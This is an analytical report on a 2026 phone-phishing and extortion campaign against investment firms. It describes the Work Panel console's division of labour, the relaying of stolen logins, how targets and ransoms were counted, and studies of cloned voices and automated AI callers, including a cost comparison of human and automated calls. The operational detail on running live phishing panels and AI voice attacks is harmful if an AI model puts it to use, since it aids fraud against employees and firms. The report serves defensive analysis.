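Work Panel users have one of three roles. Callers, whom the group hires to phone employees, have the least access. They can look up a company's employees, send a limited range of emails to set up the story, and see the login details for an internet phone account. They make the call itself through separate phone software. Before calling, they know the employee's job title and direct number, and often their manager's name.

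The manager supervises a team of callers and watches a live list of employees who have opened a fake page. When an employee types a password or a code, it appears on the manager's screen. The manager then picks the employee's next page from a fixed menu. The options include a page that announces an approval request, one that asks for the code from an authenticator app, and one that closes an invented support ticket. Meanwhile, the caller explains each step over the phone.

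Push Security's *We infiltrated a criminal phishing panel* (2026) describes a related tool in which the fake page contacts the attackers' server every second. If an attacker has picked a new page, the employee's browser loads it. To the employee, this looks like an ordinary login moving from one step to the next.

The administrator, usually one person per installation, owns the console and sets up the domains and fake pages. An administrator who fears discovery can take down every fake site with one button. The administrator can also watch any caller's screen live without the caller knowing.

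Callers never see the passwords they help to steal. According to Diallo, this is to stop them from copying logins and selling them to a rival group. The server enforces the restriction, so a technically skilled caller can't get round it by altering the web page to reveal a hidden tab.

The group doesn't need to trust its callers, because there is nothing valuable for them to steal. Operators recruit them through public underground channels after a brief test, pay them for each successful capture and can easily replace them. Advertisements on Telegram offer large sums to fluent English speakers. Push Security found that the developer of an older panel had advertised for "experienced callers" who spoke fluent English without an accent, promising six-to-seven-figure weekly returns.

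The advertisement is poor evidence of what recruits earn, and CyberScoop reports that many of UNC6671's recruits work for a small fee. It is better evidence about the callers' voices, because a group with reliable software for disguising accents would have less reason to turn away people with accents.

### Which jobs the software does

Work Panel automates most of the preparation, but people remain involved throughout the call. The table follows Diallo's description of how the work is divided, except for the manual entry of logins, which comes from Push Security's account of related panels.

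| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding staff | Lists a company's employees with job titles, phone numbers and LinkedIn profiles | The caller picks someone likely to believe a help-desk story |
| Registering a domain | Buys the address and connects it to a server | The administrator chooses the name |
| Building a fake page | Copies the logo, colours and company name for Okta and Microsoft logins | The administrator picks the type of login page and supplies an address to copy from |
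| Making the call | Stores the phone account's login details | The caller dials and talks |
| Guiding the employee | Displays the chosen page and shows whether the browser is still connected | The manager chooses each page |
| Relaying the login | Captures passwords and codes and displays them within seconds | An operator enters them on the real site |

The console gets its employee data from a commercial service that sells business contacts, mainly to sales teams. A well-researched call is therefore weak evidence of AI or an earlier break-in, since anyone with a subscription can find an analyst's direct number.

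The operators appear to relay logins by hand. Common phishing kits pass a victim's entries to the real site automatically, but Push Security found operators of the related panels doing it manually, which its researchers called "an odd choice". GuidePoint Security, working largely from the attackers' servers and domains, instead describes Work Panel's pages as forwarding logins automatically. Okta's description fits manual entry better, because the manager's screen has a copy button beside each captured password and code. If the operators do work by hand, every call that reaches the fake page requires at least two people, the caller and someone to log in.

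### Where AI appears, and where it doesn't

Diallo thinks the console's author probably built it with substantial AI assistance. The evidence is its ready-made cards, pop-up notices and animation on nearly every transition, which AI coding tools tend to produce when someone asks for a dashboard. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because human programmers also use ready-made designs, and the AI tools were trained on human work.

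Push Security, which sells browser security software, found better evidence in the code of a related panel. Some files began with long explanatory comments, including one headed "NOTES FOR NEXT SESSION". AI coding tools write such notes so that a later chat can continue the work, and a criminal would have little reason to write them by hand. The panel also sent its regular reports to the server twice, in slightly different formats. Push's researchers think an inexperienced developer pasted requests into a language model and accepted the result without understanding the existing code.

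Push Security found the panel on infrastructure that overlaps with UNC6671's. A later version of the panel used a server file with the same random-looking name as one GuidePoint Security found behind Work Panel's fake pages. The two tools therefore probably share code, although one developer could have copied it from another.

Diallo describes no feature in Work Panel for synthesising, cloning or altering speech, and states that it "has no calling capability". The callers' separate phone software could in principle include a voice changer, which would not appear in the console. But cloning a particular executive's voice requires a recording of it, and no feature Okta describes collects recordings or specifies whose voice a caller should use. In the help guide, the software's author describes the caller's job as looking up companies and using the phone account.

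In January, before the attacks, Okta described phishing kits that let callers control in real time what a victim saw in the browser. TechRepublic's *Okta Uncovers Custom Phishing Kits Built for Vishing Callers* (2026) opened its summary by saying that scammers had combined phishing websites with "real-time voice manipulation", which suggested they were using AI voices. Okta's post doesn't mention voice manipulation.

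The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) describes AnonyMousKIT, a criminal kit whose AI voice agents call theft victims and ask for their passcodes, account logins and current authentication codes. The agents pose as Apple Support rather than as someone the victim knows. AI callers were therefore available to criminals by the same summer as the hedge fund attacks. Work Panel was still built around hired people, perhaps because a suspicious employee at an investment firm is harder to persuade than someone hoping to recover a stolen phone.

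### How much of the scale the console explains

Vinod Paul claimed that attackers can now target 1,000 organisations instead of 50, but he was talking about cyberattacks on Wall Street in general. Parmar and colleagues paraphrase him as saying that AI tools had made those attacks cheaper and broader. Their story gives no source for either number.

No published count of a vishing campaign shows one group attacking 1,000 firms, although researchers will have missed some targets. Silent Push, a company that tracks attackers' domains, reported in its *Special Alert* that an earlier campaign targeted more than 100 organisations through live phishing panels. Hackread's *ShinyHunters Target 100+ Firms Using Phone Calls to Bypass SSO Security* describes a real person making those calls. Reuters counted more than 200 companies with lookalike pages this summer. Push Security counted over 400 domains,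 but these belonged to several groups and went back to 2025.

A group could probably reach that number without any AI on the phone. If 100 callers each rang ten employees a day, they could try one person at each of 1,000 firms daily. If one employee in twenty opened the fake page, the managers would have 50 logins to handle. These figures are illustrative, but 100 callers is plausible, since CyberScoop reports that UNC6671 uses hundreds.

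Work Panel spares attackers most of the effort of making 1,000 convincing fake pages by hand. Diallo says a new campaign can start within minutes, and a group can rebuild its sites within hours of losing them. This explains how a small team could prepare for so many companies at once. It also fits Larsen and colleagues' observation that attackers used domains minutes after registering them.

When fake pages are that easy to make, the number of calls limits the attacks. An administrator who doubles the number of pages gains nothing if the callers are already busy. The console also shortens the research before each call, but it can't shorten the conversation much, so the group has to find more people to make more calls at once. Adding callers is cheap because the group pays them by results, and one who fails all day costs it little beyond the phone bill.

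With the kits that Okta described in January, callers could run the relay attack and control the fake page themselves while keeping the employee talking. Doing all this alone took some technical knowledge as well as a persuasive manner. Work Panel gives the pages and passwords to a manager, so the caller only has to talk. More people can do that job, which makes recruitment easier.

The setup also changed. Diallo describes an older phishing kit as a folder of files that one criminal installed, watched and managed alone. In the basic version of the older panel that Push Security examined, anyone who found the control page could open it without a password. Work Panel, by contrast, has registration codes, separate permissions and a log of every action, much like a legitimate sales office's software.

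These were different tools, though, so the comparison does not show how a single product changed. Criminals were already selling calling skills as a service in January, and Diallo writes that Work Panel formalised a previously informal arrangement. Not every group adopted Work Panel. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes another kit, in use since April under the Pink brand, that attackers used to control fake Microsoft pages during calls. Okta tracks the group behind that kit separately from the one it ties to Work Panel.

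AI seems to have contributed indirectly to the scale of these calls. If Diallo is right about how the author built the console, AI helped one person produce and maintain software that might otherwise have needed a team. But the console's automation is ordinary programming, which needs no AI to buy a domain or copy a logo at the press of a button.

Parmar and colleagues report that Will Wilson argued financial firms had got away with lax software practices because few people had the skill to exploit them, and that AI had "commoditized this". The callers in the wider campaign didn't need a software flaw, so their success is little evidence of whether AI has made such flaws easier to attack, though it may well have.

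Criminals could rent software for relay attacks years before AI tools could build something like Work Panel. Okta's *EvilProxy phishing campaign leverages convincing impersonations of enterprise applications* describes a rented kit, first seen in 2022, that relays logins automatically and "lowers the skill barrier for criminals". AI may have increased the number of sellers and variants, since people with little programming experience can now modify a panel and pass it on.

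In other attacks, AI plays a more direct part in reaching many targets. Ticong (2026), in *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code on 100K+ Numbers in Vishing*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found a scammer using an AI coding agent on more than 100,000 phone numbers to target cryptocurrency holders. Okta's *Agentic attack tools accelerate reconnaissance of identity flows* reports that scouting and attempted break-ins across hundreds of its customers' login systems increased sharply in October and early November 2026. The login attacks are closer to the kind Paul and Wilson had in mind, because software can probe hundreds of login systems without waiting for anyone to answer the phone.

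## Who was targeted, who paid and who was behind it

Most of the targeted companies have said little publicly, but researchers can identify some of them from the web addresses of the fake login pages. The attackers put each company's name in the address to make the page look genuine, and many of these addresses can still be found after the pages have gone.

### How outsiders count the targets

The company's name goes in front of a root domain, the general part of the address. Whoever controls a root domain can add any number of names to it at no extra cost.

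Registration records show a root domain and its registration date, but not the subdomains, the names that come before it in an address. To find those, GuidePoint Security searched archives of past address lookups. Its analysts also searched a public scanning service that saves copies of web pages, looking for files that only this phishing kit uses. An address may be missing from both sources if nobody looked it up on a network that contributes to the archives or submitted it to the scanning service.

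Google, Reuters and GuidePoint each published a count, and the three numbers measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Root domains | About four months, to early August | 72 |
| Reuters | Companies with lookalike pages | About five weeks | More than 200 |
| GuidePoint Security | Companies named in front of root domains | About 120 days from 21 April | At least 83 |

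Google's figure of 72 counts root domains, not companies, and one root domain can carry fake pages for many companies. Some retellings blur this distinction. For example, Pressorg24's *Хакеры атаковали Blackstone, KKR и десятки финансовых компаний США*, a Russian summary of the Reuters story, describes the 72 as websites disguised as company pages.

Reuters found more than twice as many companies as GuidePoint in less than a third of the time, which is harder to explain. GuidePoint found 104 company addresses on 63 root domains, fewer than two per domain. By Google's count, the attackers registered a new root domain every 1.6 days in June and July, or about 22 in five weeks. If Reuters' 200 companies were all on new domains, each domain would have carried about nine. GuidePoint therefore probably saw only some of the addresses, and its "at least" count is best read as a minimum. Reuters may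 also have counted pages on older domains or pages that belonged to other groups.

Outsiders can't settle the count, because Reuters named only some of the companies. The source of Reuters' number is also slightly unclear. InfoMoney's *Hackers usam telefonemas para invadir Blackstone, KKR e outras gigantes financeiras* (2026), a Portuguese version of the story, credits it to Google in its summary line, while other accounts credit Reuters' own review of the data. Anyone counting the targets also has to decide which company an abbreviation stands for and whether to count a parent and its subsidiary as one target or two.

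All three counts measure preparation rather than calls or break-ins. Attackers can make fake pages so quickly that they lose almost nothing by preparing them for companies they never call. An archived lookup does not prove that an employee visited the page, because the lookup could have come from a security researcher's computer.

Repeated phishing pages for the same organisation are somewhat better evidence of a real attempt than a single page. GuidePoint found 12 organisations named on two root domains and three named on three or more. Its analysts suggest that the attackers either replaced pages that someone had noticed and blocked, or ran several at once.

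### How many of the targets were financial firms

In its summary, GuidePoint classes 40% of the organisations it found as hedge funds, venture capital, private equity, asset management or other financial services firms. But its table lists only 25 such firms out of 83, or 30%: 12 investment managers (a category that includes hedge funds), eight private equity and venture capital firms, and five firms in financial services.

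To reach 40%, GuidePoint would have needed 33 organisations, eight more than those rows contain. Some of the other rows would close the gap:

| Rows counted as financial | Organisations | Share of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment management, private equity and venture capital, financial services | 25 | 30% |
| The same, plus insurance (4) | 29 | 35% |
| The same, plus insurance (4) and real estate (4) | 33 | 40% |
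| The first row, plus law firms (8) but not insurance or real estate | 33 | 40% |

Insurers could reasonably count as financial firms, and some real estate companies are mainly investors in property. Law firms fit GuidePoint's wording less well. The analysts may instead have calculated the share from the 104 addresses, which would give a higher figure if the attackers had built several pages for each financial firm. The table also has small errors. It lists professional services twice, and the rows add up to 83 only if that line counts once. It also has eight law firms, while the text has nine.

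Both percentages are averages over four months, and the targets changed a great deal in that time. In April and May, GuidePoint saw pages for insurers, medical device makers, utilities and law firms. Media and energy companies followed in June. In July the attackers concentrated on private equity firms, hedge funds, asset managers and credit rating agencies, and in August on hedge funds, venture capital firms and financial exchanges. GuidePoint gives no monthly figures, but financial firms must have made up well over 30% of the targets by late summer.

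### What the ransom payments add up to

A public ledger records Bitcoin payments. An investigator who learns the address of a criminal group's wallet, for example from a ransom negotiation, can add up all the bitcoin it has received. The ledger doesn't name the payer, and the investigator has to judge which wallets belong to the group and which transfers are ransoms.

Google linked 18 wallets to BlackFile and traced about $10.7 million into them between 7 January and 12 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied to BlackFile crew* (2026). GuidePoint used data from TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, and found more than $8 million in 15 wallets since April. Its total covers BlackFile, Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon.

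Adding the two totals would count some money twice, because both include payments from April to 12 May. The wallets the two firms found therefore received between about $11 million and $19 million by late August. Any wallets they missed would raise the total.

For comparison, Krebs on Security's *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (2026) reported in October that the FBI estimates ShinyHunters has taken more than $70 million so far this year. The FBI's method may differ from wallet tracing, but the gap is large enough to suggest that UNC6671 was the smaller operation.

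GuidePoint calculated an average payment of about $600,000. Dividing its total by that average gives 13 or 14 payments, and perhaps fewer companies, since a victim can pay in instalments. The campaign prepared pages for at least 83 organisations and seems to have collected from roughly a dozen. The attackers may also have robbed companies that refused to pay, so the share that paid is not the campaign's success rate.

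Accounts of Google's findings disagree about what $750,000 represents. SiliconANGLE reports that demands typically started at $1 million to $3 million and that roughly half of the negotiations Google followed ended near $750,000. The Next Web's *Apollo blames social engineering for a four-day breach in July* also gives $750,000 as the size of some payments. Goodwin instead describes demands of $750,000 to $3 million, which makes $750,000 the lowest opening demand.

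The figure more likely describes what victims paid. Kapko reports that demands often start around $3 million and typically fall below $1 million after negotiation, and GuidePoint's average payment is also close to $750,000. A company that mistakes $750,000 for a low opening demand would expect to settle for much less than other victims seem to have paid.

### One group or several

Security companies group attacks by shared features, such as servers, code or registration habits, and give each group a label. Each company sees different victims and sets its own threshold for attributing two attacks to the same group. Their labels therefore don't always match, even when they agree about the individual attacks.

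Google's main evidence that a single group is behind the five extortion brands is their shared web infrastructure. According to CFOtech, a news site for finance executives, different brands used the same root domains. SiliconANGLE reports that identical fake pages sometimes went live on the same day on domains that different brands claimed. Сизов reports that Google suspects the group uses several names to hide how many companies it has broken into and to keep trouble in one negotiation from affecting the others.

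SecurityWeek quotes Google's analysts as accepting that "splintered affiliates" or a shared phishing service could also be plausible explanations. Affiliates carry out attacks under a group's name for a share of the money. If they left and set up on their own, their attacks would look much like the old ones.

The criminals' own account partly agrees with Google's. BlackFile announced its retirement on 11 May, although payments were still reaching its wallets the next day. CyberMaxx's *BlackFile Becomes REDACT* describes a post on Redact's site, dated 22 May, in which the group said the operation was continuing under the new name. Redact later claimed that an "exiled affiliate" had hijacked the BlackFile name. In a statement on 7 August, the day after Google's second report, Redact named Falcon as its only affiliate and denied any connection with Helix or Pink. It claimed that former affiliates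 had started separate groups and copied its methods.

Google and the criminals therefore agree that Redact succeeded BlackFile and that Falcon works with it. They disagree about Helix and Pink.

Redact had reason to deny those ties whether or not they existed, because a company is less likely to pay one group if it thinks another holds the same files. Redact also claimed that its expelled affiliates had never had access to victims' data and so could not demand a second payment. That claim would reassure a victim deciding whether to pay, but CyberMaxx describes it as unverified.

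Copying also doesn't explain all of the evidence. A rival can imitate a fake login page, but only someone who controls a root domain can add a new company's name to it. If two brands used the same root domain, their operators must have shared control of it or bought access from the same supplier. Google's other evidence about Pink is easier to imitate. TechNadu mentions a similar leak site and repeated claims about improving the security of victims who pay.

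GuidePoint also found from registration records that one customer account at a domain seller had registered all the main phishing domains, a server for the Work Panel console, a domain for sending email and a server for storing files. This is stronger evidence of a shared operator than use of the same console, because, according to Diallo, each Work Panel customer brings its own account with a domain seller. But GuidePoint doesn't show which brand demanded money from the companies named on each domain, so the finding doesn't establish whether Pink and Helix used that account.

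GuidePoint counts Pink and the Work Panel group as one group, but Okta tracks their operators separately. Okta may have seen evidence that the operators were different people, or it may require more evidence before merging two groups.

There is good evidence that the same people ran BlackFile and Redact, and that Falcon was at least a partner. Pink and Helix probably shared an operator, but this is less certain.

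### The link to the four hedge funds

The best reason to connect UNC6671 with the calls to Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma is that the group was preparing to attack hedge funds in the same weeks. GuidePoint saw seven new domains come into use within 72 hours around 20 to 22 July, about two weeks before the story by Parmar and colleagues. It also saw heavy targeting of hedge funds in August. The one reported call, from someone posing as a fund's support staff, is also consistent with that connection.

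But neither Google nor GuidePoint has publicly named any of the four hedge funds as a target. SecurityWeek's *Personal Information Exposed in Apollo Global Data Breach* does list them among the group's targets. According to the article, the list combines fake pages, domain registrations and reported break-in attempts. The four funds appear only in the reported break-in attempts, so the list adds nothing new about who made the calls.

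Other criminals were succeeding with similar methods at the time. The Next Web reports that RingCentral, which sells business phone systems, lost 1.6 million records after a phone call, and that social engineers compromised the work computers of three Levi Strauss employees. It does not attribute either attack to UNC6671. According to TechNadu, Google also uses separate labels, UNC6661 and UNC6240, for two other clusters in its work on ShinyHunters-branded thefts.

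UNC6671 is still the most likely caller. None of the four funds has published the address of the fake page. Researchers could check it against the known domains, and a match would make the link much firmer.

### UNC3753, the group that targeted law firms

UNC3753 phoned law and financial firms earlier in the year. It is easy to confuse with UNC6671 because both groups pose as IT support and demand money for stolen files. Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list UNC3753's other names as Luna Moth, Chatty Spider and Silent Ransom Group.

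The group's attacks usually begin with an email. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* describes harmless-looking messages about an invoice that worry the employee. A caller then poses as the company's IT or security staff and offers a screen-sharing session through a program such as Zoom or Teams. During the session, the caller tries to install software that gives the group control of the computer.

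A UNC3753 caller who gets a screen-sharing session does not need a fake login page, so counts of such pages could miss the group's targets entirely.

Google also suspects that people connected with UNC3753 tried to enter offices. They posed as IT technicians and planned to copy files onto USB drives. An FBI alert also described this method. Nothing published about the hedge funds mentions invoice emails, screen sharing or office visits.

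### Apollo's disclosure and the lawsuits

Apollo is the clearest case of a company that confirmed a breach after attackers built a fake page for it. According to its letter to the people affected, dated 21 August, the breach involved names, dates of birth, contact details, home addresses and Social Security numbers. The Next Web notes that the letter does not give the number of people affected, or state whether they were employees, investors or staff of companies that Apollo owns.

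The letter does not name the attackers either. It describes a "social engineering incident" similar to those at other financial firms. The method, the dates and the fake page all point to UNC6671, but Apollo has not attributed the theft to that group. No group had claimed the theft when The Next Web published its article, and Apollo had found no evidence that anyone had posted the data. That would be consistent with a ransom payment, an unfinished negotiation or thieves who had not yet decided what to do. An Apollo spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the firm had paid.

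On 12 August, more than a month after the attackers' last recorded access, Apollo learned that the affected files included personal information. The notice led to two proposed class actions in federal court in New York, which accuse the firm of failing to protect customers' personal information, according to Law360's *Apollo Shareholders Say Their Data Was Exposed To Hackers*. The suits suggest that the breach affected people outside Apollo's workforce, but their claims are so far only allegations.

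When Apollo, a very large investment company, disclosed its breach, it was the only target in the campaign with a publicly confirmed theft, according to SecurityWeek.

### The autumn: new targets and arrests

The campaign continued after Google published its list. GuidePoint found new phishing domains registered on 7, 11, 13 and 15 August, and the attackers began using the one from 13 August within about a day.

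The November study by Unit 42 also counted company names in fake web addresses. In August, financial firms appeared about twice as often as healthcare organisations, according to IntelFusions. Healthcare overtook finance in September, and in October the two were the most common targets. The share of addresses naming Australian organisations rose from under 1% in August and September to about 13% in October.

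These figures do not show that UNC6671 itself moved from hedge funds to hospitals. Unit 42's count covers several groups, including ShinyHunters and two new clusters, Vortex and Cinder, so the mix of targets would also change if one group became more active and another less so.

Police made several arrests in the autumn, but these were part of the investigation of ShinyHunters. Krebs on Security reports that Dutch police arrested a previously convicted hacker in September and seized devices that the FBI then searched. Another alleged member was in custody and cooperating with the FBI by early October. On 8 October, FBI agents arrested an executive at a Canadian firm that negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims. Prosecutors accuse the executive of conspiring in the extortion, and sources told Krebs that people at other negotiation firms might also face charges.

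If the allegation is true, some victims may have shared their plans with someone who was helping the criminals. Nobody has publicly connected these arrests with UNC6671 or with the calls to the hedge funds.

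## What experiments show about cloned voices and automated calls

Experiments can show how convincing a cloned voice would have been in the August calls and how much it would have helped an attacker posing as IT support. Without a recording of the calls, they cannot show whether the callers used one.

### How software copies a voice

Cloning software starts with a recording of the person it will imitate. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that an encoder turns the recording into a numerical description of how the person sounds. A decoder then produces speech that fits the description but contains new words. Similar voices have similar descriptions, so *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used descriptions of 192 numbers to find pairs of speakers who sounded alike.

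Cloning a voice requires a recording of anywhere from a few seconds to minutes, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023). A fund's founder may have hours of interviews online, while a help-desk technician probably has none.

The simplest tools read typed text aloud in the cloned voice. That is enough for a voicemail, but in a conversation the caller has to type each reply while the other person waits.

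Live conversion software changes a person's voice as they speak into a microphone. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* describes a system that Alobera, López and Lasa built for the security company NCC Group and made public in September 2025. The system separates the words from the features that identify the speaker, then rebuilds the words with the target's features. They trained a working version in a few hours on a laptop. The software supplied only the voice, so the specialist who made the calls also had to study the target's speech rhythms and prepare a story.

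In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that carries on phone calls without a human operator. Speech recognition turned the other person's words into text, a language model wrote a reply, and speech synthesis read it aloud. Automated callers can use cloned voices, but this one used ready-made synthetic voices.

Delay is a problem because people in conversation usually answer within a fraction of a second. The automated caller's average delay was 2.1 seconds or less in three-quarters of the calls. Answering sooner risks interrupting the other person, because the software has to infer from a pause whether they have finished. When people spelled out a password in bursts, it often treated a pause as the end and interrupted them. Newer systems may well be faster, and interruptions would matter less in the attacks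 on financial firms, where the victim types the password into a fake page.

Telephone sound quality helps the attacker. A traditional phone line cuts off most sound above about 3,400 hertz, including some of the fine detail that could reveal synthetic speech. Listeners may also blame any remaining oddities on a bad connection. The listening experiments described next used clean recordings, so they don't measure how much a phone line hides the signs of a cloned voice.

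### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues used voice clones of 220 speakers to test how well listeners can tell whether two recordings come from the same person. They separately tested how well listeners can tell whether a voice is real.

In the identity experiment, 304 people heard pairs of short clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. The median listener also answered "same" for 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone of the other speaker, compared with 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

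Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The listeners in these experiments did not know the speakers, whereas an employee who gets a call from a supposed boss may have heard the real boss every day for years and might notice phrasing the boss wouldn't use. But Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, and people in real situations may pay less attention to it.

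Longer clips and unscripted clips were easier to classify as real or AI-generated. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, which may help expose a synthetic voice but may not expose an impersonation. In the identity experiment, longer clips made listeners more likely to answer "same person", though that analysis combined real and cloned pairs.

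Clones can also sound more human than synthetic voices that don't copy anyone. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British residents listened to 40 real voices, 40 clones of those voices and 40 generic synthetic voices. They labelled 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices as human.

Such percentages depend partly on what else people hear, and convincing fakes seem to make people doubt real voices. In two earlier experiments, Lavan and colleagues played the same real recordings to different groups. Listeners labelled 81% of these recordings as human when the other voices were generic, but only 62% when the others were clones.

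The conditions favoured the software. Each voice spoke a single sentence, and the researchers removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings. They also remade synthetic clips that had obvious faults, which a caller can't do during a live call.

A voice that sounds less human can still seem trustworthy. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate the trustworthiness of voices from 0 to 100 before telling them that some were synthetic. The generic synthetic voices averaged 58 and the real ones 54. Listeners also rated the generic voices as more dominant, which might suit a caller pretending to enforce a compulsory security update.

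*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 American listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half read by people and half by generic synthetic voices. The listeners classified 37.5% correctly. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so the score can't fairly be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

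In a separate, more informative analysis, the same researchers found that listeners had almost no ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart. The most common label was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Many listeners treated an "um" or a pause as a sign of a real person, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions of each script. The nine listeners who had taken part in security awareness programmes scored about 40%, hardly better than the group as a whole.

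This seems to conflict with Lavan and colleagues' finding that generic voices were fairly easy to spot. But Bhatti and colleagues used only two synthetic voices and two human readers, so their result may reflect those four voices. The hesitations may also have made the synthetic voices more convincing.

### Do people do what an automated caller asks?

A convincing voice helps an attacker only if the listener does what the caller wants. In some experiments, people complied with callers whose voices were plainly artificial.

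For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues sent recorded messages to the work phones of 3,000 university staff in 2017, asking for the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. None of the staff knew about the study. Most calls reached voicemail, but 148 people entered digits. After excluding those who later said the scam had not convinced them, the researchers estimated that it had possibly tricked 111 people, or 3.7% of everyone called.

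The caller's story made much more difference than the voice. Messages supposedly from a made-up university payroll office possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, while messages supposedly from the tax authority possibly tricked 3 of 600. The payroll calls also showed a local number, which may explain part of the gap. A recorded human voice possibly tricked 6 of 300 people and a synthetic one 2 of 300, a difference that could be due to chance.

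The study was unusually realistic because its subjects were real employees at work. But for ethical reasons, the researchers did not record which digits people pressed, and some people said they had entered false ones. Four digits may also have seemed safer to give than a password. The messages could not answer questions, so the study provides little evidence about software that can hold a conversation.

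Figueiredo and colleagues tested such software on 240 paid volunteers, who played a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls, and in one the caller tried to get confidential information. Overall, 52% disclosed it, including 77% of those told only to act professionally and 33% of those given the strongest warnings, who were told that scammers had already phoned the company.

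In one version, the caller posed as the company's IT support and asked for a username and password because of a compulsory security update. This version worked on 35 of 80 people (44%), including 6 of the 20 given the strongest warnings. Attackers used a similar story against financial firms.

After the researchers revealed that the callers were software, 82% of the volunteers said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 52% disclosed information, at least a third of all the volunteers both disclosed information and said they had recognised the software. Some may have overstated how quickly they noticed, since they already knew the answer when the researchers asked.

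The setting probably raised the disclosure rate. The volunteers had agreed to join studies that involve deception, they were given fictional passwords, and their role was to help callers. A real employee who gives away a login could lose their job. The experiment did not test human callers, so it can't show whether the software did better or worse than a person would have.

The closest comparison for a human caller is an experiment reported in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues. Four students phoned university researchers at work, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. Of the 26 people who had received no warning about scams, 12 (46%) complied. The employees believed the request was real and the callers did not imitate anyone, but the sample was small and came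 from one university.

The Dutch employees had to run a program on their own work computers, while the volunteers only had to read out an invented password. The similar results, 44% and 46%, therefore don't show that software and people are equally persuasive.

A fairer comparison comes from a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to pursue late payments. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed cases in which the company had randomly assigned borrowers to one or the other for the first few days. On the first answered call, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower with AI, and the share who repaid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average.

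These were real debts, so the stakes were much higher than in a role-play. But the software dates from about 2021, before today's language models, and repaying a debt is harder than approving a login that seems routine. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled salespeople. Sales fell by 80% when the callers said at the start that they were AI, which a criminal would have no reason to do.

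Language models have become more persuasive since then, at least in writing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that messages written by AI and by people were almost equally persuasive on average, although results varied widely between studies. A June 2026 paper is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

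The evidence for speech is weaker. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), AI changed people's views in spoken conversation more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could also read a transcript. The study also measured changes in opinion, which is quite different from getting someone to reveal a password at work.

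NCC Group's tests came closer to a real attack. Alobera and colleagues used live voice conversion and faked caller numbers against real organisations. They obtained confidential information and got staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. Mandiant was using AI voice spoofing in its own security tests by July 2024, according to *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Astranova and Issa, 2024).

NCC Group's results show that live cloning can work against employees doing their normal jobs, but the report doesn't say how many calls were made or how many failed, so the success rate can't be calculated. NCC Group sells such tests and has reason to publicise the successful ones. The report also has no comparison calls in which the same skilled caller used an ordinary voice and a faked number, so some of the calls might have succeeded without cloning.

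### When a cheap call beats a persuasive one

Simple arithmetic shows when an attacker would prefer software to people:

**Expected successes = calls made × share answered × share who comply**

Suppose a group has phone numbers for 1,000 employees of investment firms, and 30% of them answer. Hired callers cost $5 a call and get a login from 10% of the people who answer. Automated calls cost $0.39 each and get a login from 5% of the people who answer. The $0.39 is a 2024 estimate by Figueiredo and colleagues, and the other figures are assumptions for illustration.

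| | Hired callers | Automated callers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls answered | 300 | 300 |
| Logins obtained | 30 | 15 |
| Total cost | $5,000 | $390 |
| Cost per login | $167 | $26 |

Software is much cheaper per login but gets only half as many logins from the same list. Using human callers costs $4,610 more and yields 15 more logins, or about $307 for each extra login. GuidePoint Security put the average ransom payment in the wider campaign at about $600,000. If one login in a hundred led to such a payment, each login would be worth $6,000 on average. A group with a short list of rich targets should therefore choose whichever caller persuades more people, almost regardless of price.

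The answer changes if the group has plenty of phone numbers but only $5,000, which pays for 1,000 calls by people or about 12,800 by software. At the assumed rates, software would obtain about 192 logins, compared with 30 for people. Software would match the hired callers even if it persuaded only 0.8% of those who answered. The scammer who targeted cryptocurrency holders with a list of more than 100,000 numbers was closer to this position.

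Hedge funds look more like the short list. The number of large funds is limited, and calling more people at each one makes discovery more likely. Tu and colleagues saw this at their university, where one department identified the scam less than three hours after the calls began and later warned its staff by email. The university's telephone office started blocking the calls the same day because they were overloading the lines. Automated calls to hundreds of people at one fund in a morning would probably get similar attention.

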